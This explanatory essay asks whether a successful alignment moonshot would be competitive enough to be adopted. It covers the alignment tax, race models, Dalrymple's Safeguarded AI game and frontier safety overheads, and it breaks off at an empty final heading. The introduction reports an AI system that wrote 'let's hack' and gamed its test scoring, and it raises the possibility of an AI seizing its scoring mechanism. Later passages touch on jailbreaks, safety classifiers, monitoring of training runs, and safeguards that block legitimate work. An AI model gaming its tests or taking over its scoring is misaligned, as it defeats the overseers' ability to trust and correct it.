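# Would a successful alignment moonshot be competitive enough to be adopted?

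## What is an alignment moonshot, and what does "competitive" mean for it?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Many researchers would also like to speak of an AI's goals or values. However, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so most research concentrates on behaviour. Alignment is difficult partly because a developer has to turn an aim into something that a training process can score, and a system that optimises hard for the score may reach it in ways nobody wanted. In one documented case, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without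 solving the problems. Even if the score is correct, a system could also score well by seizing control of the scoring mechanism. Alignment matters more as systems become more capable, because the more intelligent side has a large advantage in a conflict of interests.

An alignment moonshot is a research programme that is unlikely to succeed but would make advanced AI much safer if it did. Most current alignment work adjusts, tests and monitors the kind of machine-learning models that companies already sell, whereas a moonshot would build AI on a different basis. Two examples are guaranteed-safe AI, which relies on mathematical proof, and whole brain emulation, which relies on copying a human brain.

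### Proof and copying

Guaranteed-safe AI builds on formal verification, an established technique in software engineering. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what a system must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that the system meets it. A machine checks the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar assurance for AI that acts in the world, using three components. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model or, without a full proof, an upper bound on the probability that it will not.

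Suppose the requirement is that the AI never takes an action that harms a person. Somebody has to define "harm" and "cause" formally, which is hard, and the world model has to predict whether a given action in a given context would lead to harm. If the definitions or the world model are wrong, the system can be dangerous even if the proof is valid. Proof is still appealing because testing gives weaker assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. But proof is not yet feasible for the most capable AI. Casper and colleagues judge that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

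Whole brain emulation would copy an existing mind. Researchers would record a brain's activity, map its wiring and use both to build a computer model detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

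The safety motive is that an AI with a humanlike architecture might be easier to align with human values. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among several reasons for the research but do not argue for it at length. People are not reliably safe, so the AI's safety would depend heavily on whose brain the researchers copied. The technology is also "likely a few decades" away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

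### Why adoption is a separate question

Even if one of these programmes succeeded, developers might not use the result. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe systems could remain competitive with AI that carries no guarantee, but they concede that a technical solution is not enough unless the world implements it. There is already some reason to worry about adoption. According to Casper and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives to adopt them. Existing methods such as monitoring and adversarial testing are also far less demanding for a company than changing the whole basis of its product.

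The chance that a moonshot makes AI safer in practice is its chance of technical success multiplied by the chance that a success would be adopted. If these were, for illustration, 5% and 20%, the overall chance would be 1%. Doubling either one would raise it to 2%, so a funder should care about whichever doubling is cheaper. For a very hard technical problem, that may well be doubling the chance of adoption. Raising one chance can also lower the other. If a design doubles the chance of a proof but makes the system so slow that the chance of adoption halves, the overall chance stays the same.

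People in the field disagree about whether technical difficulty or competitive pressure matters more. *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* sketches the positions. On one view, alignment is unsolved, solving it is mostly all-or-nothing, and competitive pressure is a side issue. On another, alignment is not hard and the whole problem is incentives. People who hold neither view think researchers must solve alignment and then either make the solution very cheap or get rivals to coordinate. The question of adoption matters most to this last group, because a moonshot could solve the technical problem and still fail commercially.

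### The alignment tax

The standard term for the commercial hurdle is the "alignment tax", which is whatever a developer loses by building the safer system instead of the less safe one. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, markovial warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the loss may be developers' time, extra computation or weaker performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax presumably lies in between.

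The reasoning about the no-tax case is slightly incomplete for a moonshot because it leaves out the cost of switching. A company that has built its data centres, staff and products around machine learning would have to pay to switch even to an equally good alternative, and the alignment tax should include that cost.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that all of them do. The other is to reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align. A moonshot is an extreme case of this last option. It tries to supply a new kind of system with safety built in, but may still leave developers with a large tax.

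How much a buyer will give up for alignment depends on the buyer and the mood of the time. In a January 2026 strategy quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US Department of Defense accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A buyer with that view would be very reluctant to accept delay for the sake of better alignment.

Delay is one of three taxes that Jan Leike separated while he was leading alignment work at OpenAI. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defines them as follows:

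- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment: researchers' time, computation, payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time on the calendar between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

Leike also proposes a way to measure lost performance. The aligned model spends extra computation when it answers, until it does as well as the unaligned one, and the extra computation is the tax. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten and a single answer on the rest, average computation rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first answer on the hard tasks as extra.) This measure is useful because it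 converts a gap in ability into a computing cost, but it only works where more computation can close the gap.

The tax can also be negative. OpenAI used human feedback to train its InstructGPT models to follow instructions. This made them so much easier to use that people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter model without that training, so companies readily adopted the technique.

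### An attempt at a mathematical definition

Leike's measure is practical, and it does not explain why a tax exists. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the tax from the internal geometry of a neural network. Such a network turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers, of some dimension d. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, v, and that each capability corresponds to another. Alignment training shifts the vectors, but by no more than a budget B, because developers restrict how far such training may move a model from its starting point. The tax rate is then

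τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where P_C v is the shadow that the safety direction casts on the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate runs from 0, where safety has nothing to do with any capability, to 1, where it lies entirely among them. If the developer insists on leaving every capability unchanged, the largest possible gain in safety is B√(1 − τ). At τ = 0 that is the full budget, at τ = 0.25 it is about 87% of the budget, and at τ = 1 it is nothing.

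Young then splits the rate into two parts. The first reflects real overlap between safety and capability in the data, and it remains however large the model gets. The second comes from crowding, because a network packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions. This part shrinks as models grow, provided that the number of capabilities grows more slowly than d. A developer could in principle tell the two parts apart by plotting the tax on each task against model size.

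The theory assumes that safety and capabilities are directions in the network, and Young does not offer earlier experimental findings as proof of it. The definition of τ is also awkward because squaring removes the sign, so τ equals 1 both when safety and capability point in opposite directions and when they point in the same direction. In the second case, Young's equations have the two rising together, which is not a tax. So τ seems better described as a measure of how entangled safety and capability are.

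Another limit for moonshots is that both this definition and Leike's performance tax compare a model with an unaligned version of itself. A brain emulation has no unaligned version, and a system designed around a proof may have none that anyone would build. Whether such systems are adopted depends on how they compare with other developers' products.

### Three kinds of competitiveness

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is available about as soon. Different contests favor different kinds of competitiveness, and Kokotajlo uses three hypothetical futures to show how much that matters.

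In the first, which he calls "FOOM", an AI system that reaches a certain level improves extremely fast, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Finishing first matters more than almost anything else, so a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In the second, a gradual economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades. The designs that spread are those with the best mix of cost and performance, and arriving late hardly matters. In the third, the final conflict, the economy develops in the same way while a few powerful factions struggle for almost a decade through propaganda, coalition-building and cold warfare. Clever strategy matters more than wealth, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price.

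Kokotajlo evaluates three safety proposals against these futures. He calls his verdicts quick and illustrative, and does not claim that these futures are the most likely.

| Proposal | Date | Cost | Performance | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: train leading AI systems to have human values | Weak | Fairly strong | Very strong | Gradual takeover, where there is time to get it right |
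| Iterated distillation and amplification: train AI to imitate people, then scale it up | Decent | Weaker | Weaker | FOOM, if it is good enough to start the rapid improvement |
| Impact regularisation: make AI avoid large effects on the world | Fairly strong | Strong | Depends on the contest | Gradual takeover, but not the final conflict |

The last row shows most clearly that the same system can be competitive in one future and not in another. An AI that avoids large effects can do ordinary commercial work well enough to hold its own in a growing economy, but it is close to useless as an adviser to a government in a struggle for power, because such an adviser has to have large effects.

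Moonshots divide in the same way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an essay that draws on rough estimates made with an AI model's help, expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to arrive before any human emulation. It estimates that emulation would then take about another year or more, even with such AI doing the research. In FOOM, where a delay of 100 days is fatal, even a perfect emulation would come too late. In a takeover lasting decades, a year's delay would be negligible, and whether emulation was competitive would depend on the cost of hardware. In the final conflict, an emulation could be late and very expensive and still be worth having, but only if it gave better advice than the rival AI.

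A guaranteed-safe system would be different, because its builders can prove things only about situations they can model. This favours well-understood industrial tasks over propaganda and diplomacy, so the system might do better in a slow economic contest than in a political one, as long as the models and proofs did not cost too much to write.

More generally, Kokotajlo doubts any plan in which aligned AI has to outcompete unaligned AI, because at least one unaligned AI will gain an edge by cutting ethical corners that aligned ones will not. The edge may be small, in which case it matters only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Small advantages add up over a long contest, but a very short one leaves no time for alignment. He tentatively hopes for a future in between, where being early matters moderately.

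### Four forms of adoption

So far "adoption" has mostly meant winning customers. A safer system could also come into use in other ways, and how large an alignment tax it could have and still be adopted depends on which.

The bar for competitiveness is highest when customers are free to choose between products. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, since customers can switch easily. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Safety can also attract customers. Casper and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security have become a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. A convincing guarantee would be worth money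 to customers held back by those doubts.

Legal compulsion means that the law requires the safer system, or sets a safety standard that only the safer system can meet. The tax then falls on every company the law covers, so bearing it no longer means losing customers to a less careful competitor that the law also covers. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass strict safety certification. Competitors outside the law's reach remain a problem, and may be the main one for AI.

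Niche use means the safer system outcompetes less safe ones only where failure is very expensive, for example in controlling a power grid. Buyers there may pay more than the general market would, and a narrow task is easier to specify and model. But the less safe systems keep running everywhere else, and one of them could cause a catastrophe.

The remaining route is one decisive use by a single actor. A government or a leading company might use the safe system to end the acute risk period, the time when someone could build a catastrophically unsafe AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Such an actor needs no customers and can accept enormous running costs. Leike makes a similar calculation for AI that does alignment research. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%, and he thinks a performance tax of ten or even a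 hundred times could be acceptable there. But an actor that is six months ahead of its rivals cannot wait a year for the safer system, however much money it has.

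## How large a penalty could a safer system carry and still be chosen?

When several developers compete to build the most powerful AI, the penalty that one of them can accept for safety depends on the others. A developer that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to make its system safer, but one that is level with its rivals may lose the race by accepting even a small penalty, unless they accept the same penalty. Economists and safety researchers have built mathematical models of both situations. The models are far too simple to serve as forecasts, but they help show which quantities determine how large a penalty a developer can accept.

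### Paying for safety out of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

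A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the trim adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

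s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because skimping on precautions gains a team little when skill varies widely.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

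| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving teams more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. And when μ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

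The rule s = Δ/e is the most useful part of the model for an alignment moonshot, because it shows how large a penalty a leader can bear. Complete safety lowers performance by one unit, and the leader will accept that only if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e). The lead has to cover the whole penalty when enmity is 1, but only half of it when enmity is 0.5, because the runner-up could then overtake only by taking a risk that it would rather not take. In the model, a leader can choose partial safety, but it can't adopt 90% of a new kind of AI, so a leader whose lead is slightly too small may well not adopt a moonshot's system at all.

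### Races that luck can decide

Two assumptions make this model harsh on safety: the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax both. They consider two states with scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and let luck play a part:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

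The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. Suppose two states are equally capable, but one is completely safe and the other takes no precautions, so their scores differ by 1. The safe state wins half the time at m = 0, 27% of the time at m = 1, about 5% of the time at m = 3, and less than once in 20,000 races at m = 10. The same penalty can therefore be tolerable or hopeless, depending on m.

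When decisiveness is low, the states take full precautions because cutting corners barely improves their odds. As decisiveness increases from there, risk almost always rises. Learning about each other's capabilities may lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they are close. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the same work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, reports that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, overall risk is higher because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care, as with carbon emissions.

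Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a technology race to be less decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Building advanced AI by scaling up a known kind of machine-learning model seems closer to the second case. That is bad for a moonshot, because its rivals would be on the more predictable path.

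A related model, by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, describes what happens after a breakthrough that makes safety easier to achieve for everyone. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how companies might still take as much risk as before. Each company could use the breakthrough to become safer at the same level of performance, but competition pushes it to build something more capable at the old level of risk instead. This is called risk compensation, and it also occurs in milder forms with seatbelts and bicycle helmets.

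Small safety improvements reliably reduce risk only if companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. Otherwise, companies may use the extra safety to push performance further, and only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk. This is an argument for moonshots over incremental work. But a guaranteed-safe system comes with an agreed upper bound on risk, and developers could loosen that bound to gain speed. If a bound of one in a hundred allows a much faster product than one in a million, competition will favour the looser bound.

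There is a little evidence on how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk to the participant who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not to attitudes to risk alone. Because the risk fell on no one else, the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a rival than of how a company would treat a catastrophe shared by everyone.

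### Turning a compute penalty into delay

In practice developers measure their leads in months, whereas a safer system's penalty may be that it needs more computation. A simple formula converts one into the other. Suppose that the safer system needs k times as much computation as a mainstream system of the same ability, and that the computation available to each developer grows by a factor of g every year. The safer system then matches what its rivals could build when they had k times less computation, so it lags behind them by

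delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

years. For illustration, assume that computing capacity grows fivefold a year, so g = 5. If better algorithms also make each chip three times as productive every year, g is 15.

| Extra computation needed (k) | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.85 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

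The formula also gives the largest penalty a developer can accept without falling behind, which is k = g^L for a lead of L years. With a six-month lead, this is a factor of 2.2 if g = 5, or 3.9 if g = 15. With a one-year lead, it is 5 or 15. So a 30% penalty, as in Leike's example, would delay a leader very little, while a hundredfold penalty would use up almost any realistic lead. The delay is also how long rivals would have to pause for the safer system to catch up, if its developer's resources kept growing in the meantime.

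The formula rests on several assumptions that may fail:

- The penalty stays constant. If the safer system gained nothing from improvements in mainstream algorithms, k would triple every year and the delay would grow by about five months a year.
- Growth stays constant. If g fell to 2, a hundredfold penalty would mean a delay of 6.6 years. If AI sped up AI research, the delay would shorten, but rivals might do in those months what used to take them years.
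- Developers have equal resources. A government with a hundred times as many chips as anyone else could pay a hundredfold penalty with no delay.
- More computation can close the gap. It may not if the system is waiting for people to write and check a world model, or to scan a brain.
- The penalty falls on training. If the safer system instead costs more to run, it could be ready on time and simply be expensive, which matters less to a user who needs only a few answers.

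If a safety process slows every step of the work, the delay is longer when more work remains. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over a set number of development rounds, in which safe developers pay an extra cost and unsafe ones move s times as fast. If s is 1.25, an unsafe developer finishes about two months ahead in a race that would take a safe one a year, and two years ahead in a race that would take ten. A safe developer can therefore bear the slowdown easily near the end of a race, but it severely hurts their chances if it applies from the start.

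Losing the lead is also dangerous, both for the leader and for others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that switched to a safe but slow system could let such a laggard catch up, and so give it a reason to deploy an unsafe one.

### The Safeguarded AI game

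Developers may be able to accept a much larger penalty if they all accept it together. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) tries to work out how much larger. The document is the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only where a proof shows the risk to be below an agreed bound. Dalrymple acknowledges a common view that such guarantees, even if possible, would take too long and provide too little value compared with using frontier models directly.

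In Dalrymple's game, two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. A player who chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until those systems have ended the acute risk period, which takes T years. During those years the player earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, and afterwards it earns the full amount. Dalrymple claims that a new cooperative equilibrium becomes possible if T is under 15 years and α₀ is over 5%.

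The fraction of total value that a safe player keeps is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where γ = 1/1.0533. This discounts future earnings by 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple was writing. The term γ^T is the share of all discounted value that comes after year T. For T = 10 it is 59%, so a player who earned nothing at all for ten years would still keep 59% of the value.

The other assumptions are as follows. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, and safe design has a 0.6% chance. An accident is worth 0, and winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but one who chooses safe design wins only 5% of the time against one who chooses mainstream AI. The loser gets 10% of what the winner gets if mainstream AI wins and at least 99% if safe design wins, because a winner with safe design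 is meant to share.

If both players choose mainstream AI, each can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275. A player who chooses mainstream AI against a safe opponent can expect about 0.5, since it nearly always wins and then has an even chance of an accident. If both choose safe design, each gets slightly less than α. What happens next depends on the order of these payoffs, which can produce three games:

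- In a deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual safety, so there is nothing to agree on.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual safety to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement would need enforcement.
- In a stag hunt, each prefers safety if the other is safe and racing if the other races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone.

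Dalrymple marks three points on a chart of these games. The first is how people currently perceive guaranteed-safe AI, as needing 30 years of research and keeping 3% of the value in the meantime. The second is how they would perceive it after a successful programme (13 years and 6%), and the third is what would actually be true after one (10 years and 20%). The table below applies his formulas to these points and to the exact limits he names, 15 years and 5%.

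| Years and value kept | α | Both safe | Racing against a safe player | Safe against a racing player | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| 15 years, 5% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 10 years, 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

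The game is a deadlock if α is below about 0.28 and a stag hunt if it is above about 0.51. The limits of 15 years and 5% are therefore slightly too generous together. A safe path that keeps 5% of the value has to take less than about 14 years, and one that takes 15 years has to keep almost 9%.

The accessible edition of the thesis, in which Dalrymple describes the chart in words, has a more confusing discrepancy. It limits the stag hunt to 14 years or less and at least 50% of the value, but places the points with 6% and 20% inside it. The formulas support that placement. The boundaries between the games are curves, and the percentages in the description are roughly where those curves would level off for a very long safe path.

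### Would anyone accept a 95% loss?

In the model, a safe path that gives up 95% of AI's economic value could still spread without worldwide enforcement, for two reasons. First, the loss is temporary. Keeping 6% of the value for 13 years and all of it afterwards preserves 54% of the total, and if the safe path took 13 years or less, it could earn nothing in the meantime and still produce a stag hunt. Second, the alternative carries an even chance of disaster. As a rule of thumb, mutual safety is stable if α is greater than the chance that mainstream AI does not end in an accident.

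The answer this rule gives depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of an accident, even though Dalrymple calls that figure "minimally confident". If players thought the chance was 20%, a safe path that kept 6% of the value would have to finish in a little over four years. At 10%, it would have to finish in under two.

The discount rate matters as much. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year cares much less about what happens after year 13. At that rate, the point with 13 years and 6% becomes a deadlock and the one with 10 years and 20% becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With ten years and about 17% of the value kept, a government that discounts at 1% would prefer mutual safety once the chance of an accident passed about 9%, compared with 34% at Dalrymple's main rate. So a company may reject a safe path that a state would accept.

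The model is too pessimistic about safety in one respect, because it counts a world without AI profits as no better than a world after a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* avoids this by comparing building superintelligent AI with not building it. If winning is worth W and disaster is worse than the status quo by D, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. These figures assume that whoever decides weighs disaster that heavily, which a company that counts only its own lost profits would not do.

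### Trusting the other player

A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium. In Dalrymple's game, a player who chooses safety while the other races gets 0.07 or 0.08, compared with 0.28 for racing too. At 13 years and 6%, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 87% sure that the other will too. At 10 years and 20%, 55% is enough. A smaller penalty therefore helps even after the game has become a stag hunt, because players need less trust in each other. The actual number of players matters too. If five rivals were each independently 97% likely to comply, the chance that all five would comply would be only 86%.

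Some developers seem to have stag-hunt preferences. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology that might destroy them both. In the model, firms with little trust in each other's rationality race until disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small.

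Faster monitoring generally helps, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and follow. At moderate levels of trust, however, the first improvements in speed can backfire, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation instead of stopping first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. Firms race if the risk is low, may either race or show restraint if it is intermediate, and show restraint if it is high. Faster safety research favours restraint, but firms may still race even when that research almost keeps pace with AI. Restraint is also harder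 to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before others respond.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the information is used differently. In their race, teams learn how close their rivals are and then make a single choice about safety. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can see whether a rival is keeping to the agreement and respond. An agreement to adopt a safer kind of AI would need to let firms check that rivals were complying, which would also reveal something about how close those rivals were.

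Competition law might also make companies hesitate to enter such an agreement. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of antitrust action can deter developers from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded. A joint commitment to forgo most of AI's value for a decade would be an extreme case, since it would restrict what competitors sell. ARIA now considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than it did before (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, revised programme thesis, May 2026).

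## What do frontier developers give up for safety now?

The calculations so far assume a penalty, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, already accept real ones. Their conduct roughly shows how much capability, computation and time they will give up for safety, though not the most they would ever accept.

### Lost ability

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early measurement of the ability lost when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts and ranked the model's own answers. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common-sense sentence completion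 (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original training, which was to predict text, greatly reduced these losses, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

The remaining losses did not stop the method from spreading, probably because they affected tasks that customers seldom requested. In OpenAI's sample of prompts, 45.6% were requests to generate text and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied passage, which is what SQuAD and DROP test. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The sample may favor InstructGPT slightly, since many of the prompts came from people already trying earlier versions of it.

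A lower benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict a loss of customers. But an alignment moonshot may not improve the product as human feedback did. For example, a proof that an AI system will not cause a certain harm does not make the system better at everyday tasks such as writing emails.

The tax looks more serious for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, because reasoning is much of what their users pay for. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to reason made it more capable but less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored the safety but removed some of the reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the two sets of safety examples Huang and colleagues tried, the one that made the model safer also reduced its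 general ability more. Young reads the same experiment as evidence that safety training harms reasoning more than other capabilities.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions training on shorter chains of safety reasoning, and freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. The 2025 survey concludes that the methods it covers still leave a slight loss. A later method, *SAVeR²* (2026), aims to avoid any loss. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains on them with rewards that a program can verify. Researchers evidently consider even a slight loss of reasoning worth removing, which is a bad sign for a system that would reason much worse than its rivals.

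### Extra computation

Other safeguards leave the model unchanged and add computation around it. Anthropic, for example, uses smaller models called classifiers to check conversations for dangerous requests and answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

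*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, and the one built for production use was both the hardest to get around and the one that needed the least compute. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple calculation on the model's internal activity. Only exchanges the probe finds suspicious get a second check, which uses more compute. In a hypothetical example, if the probe adds 1% to the compute for every exchange, the second check adds 24%, and the probe passes on one exchange in twenty, the average overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 24%, or 2.2%.

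A developer seems able to tolerate an overhead of about a quarter, but with a strong incentive to eliminate it. Anthropic's redesign doesn't establish that the company found 24% intolerable, because its researchers had presented the first version as practical and the redesign also improved security.

OpenAI reached a similar figure using a different method. In August 2026 it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score) that involved tools and its more capable models. Simple detectors check all the text the model produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation that the system monitors. If the same 20% applied to all of a developer's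 computation, the formula in the previous section would give a delay of three and a half to six weeks.

Safety measures also inconvenience customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere more at launch than it wanted in the long run, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It therefore knowingly sold a product that was worse for some customers, though most of the product's value was unaffected.

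### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

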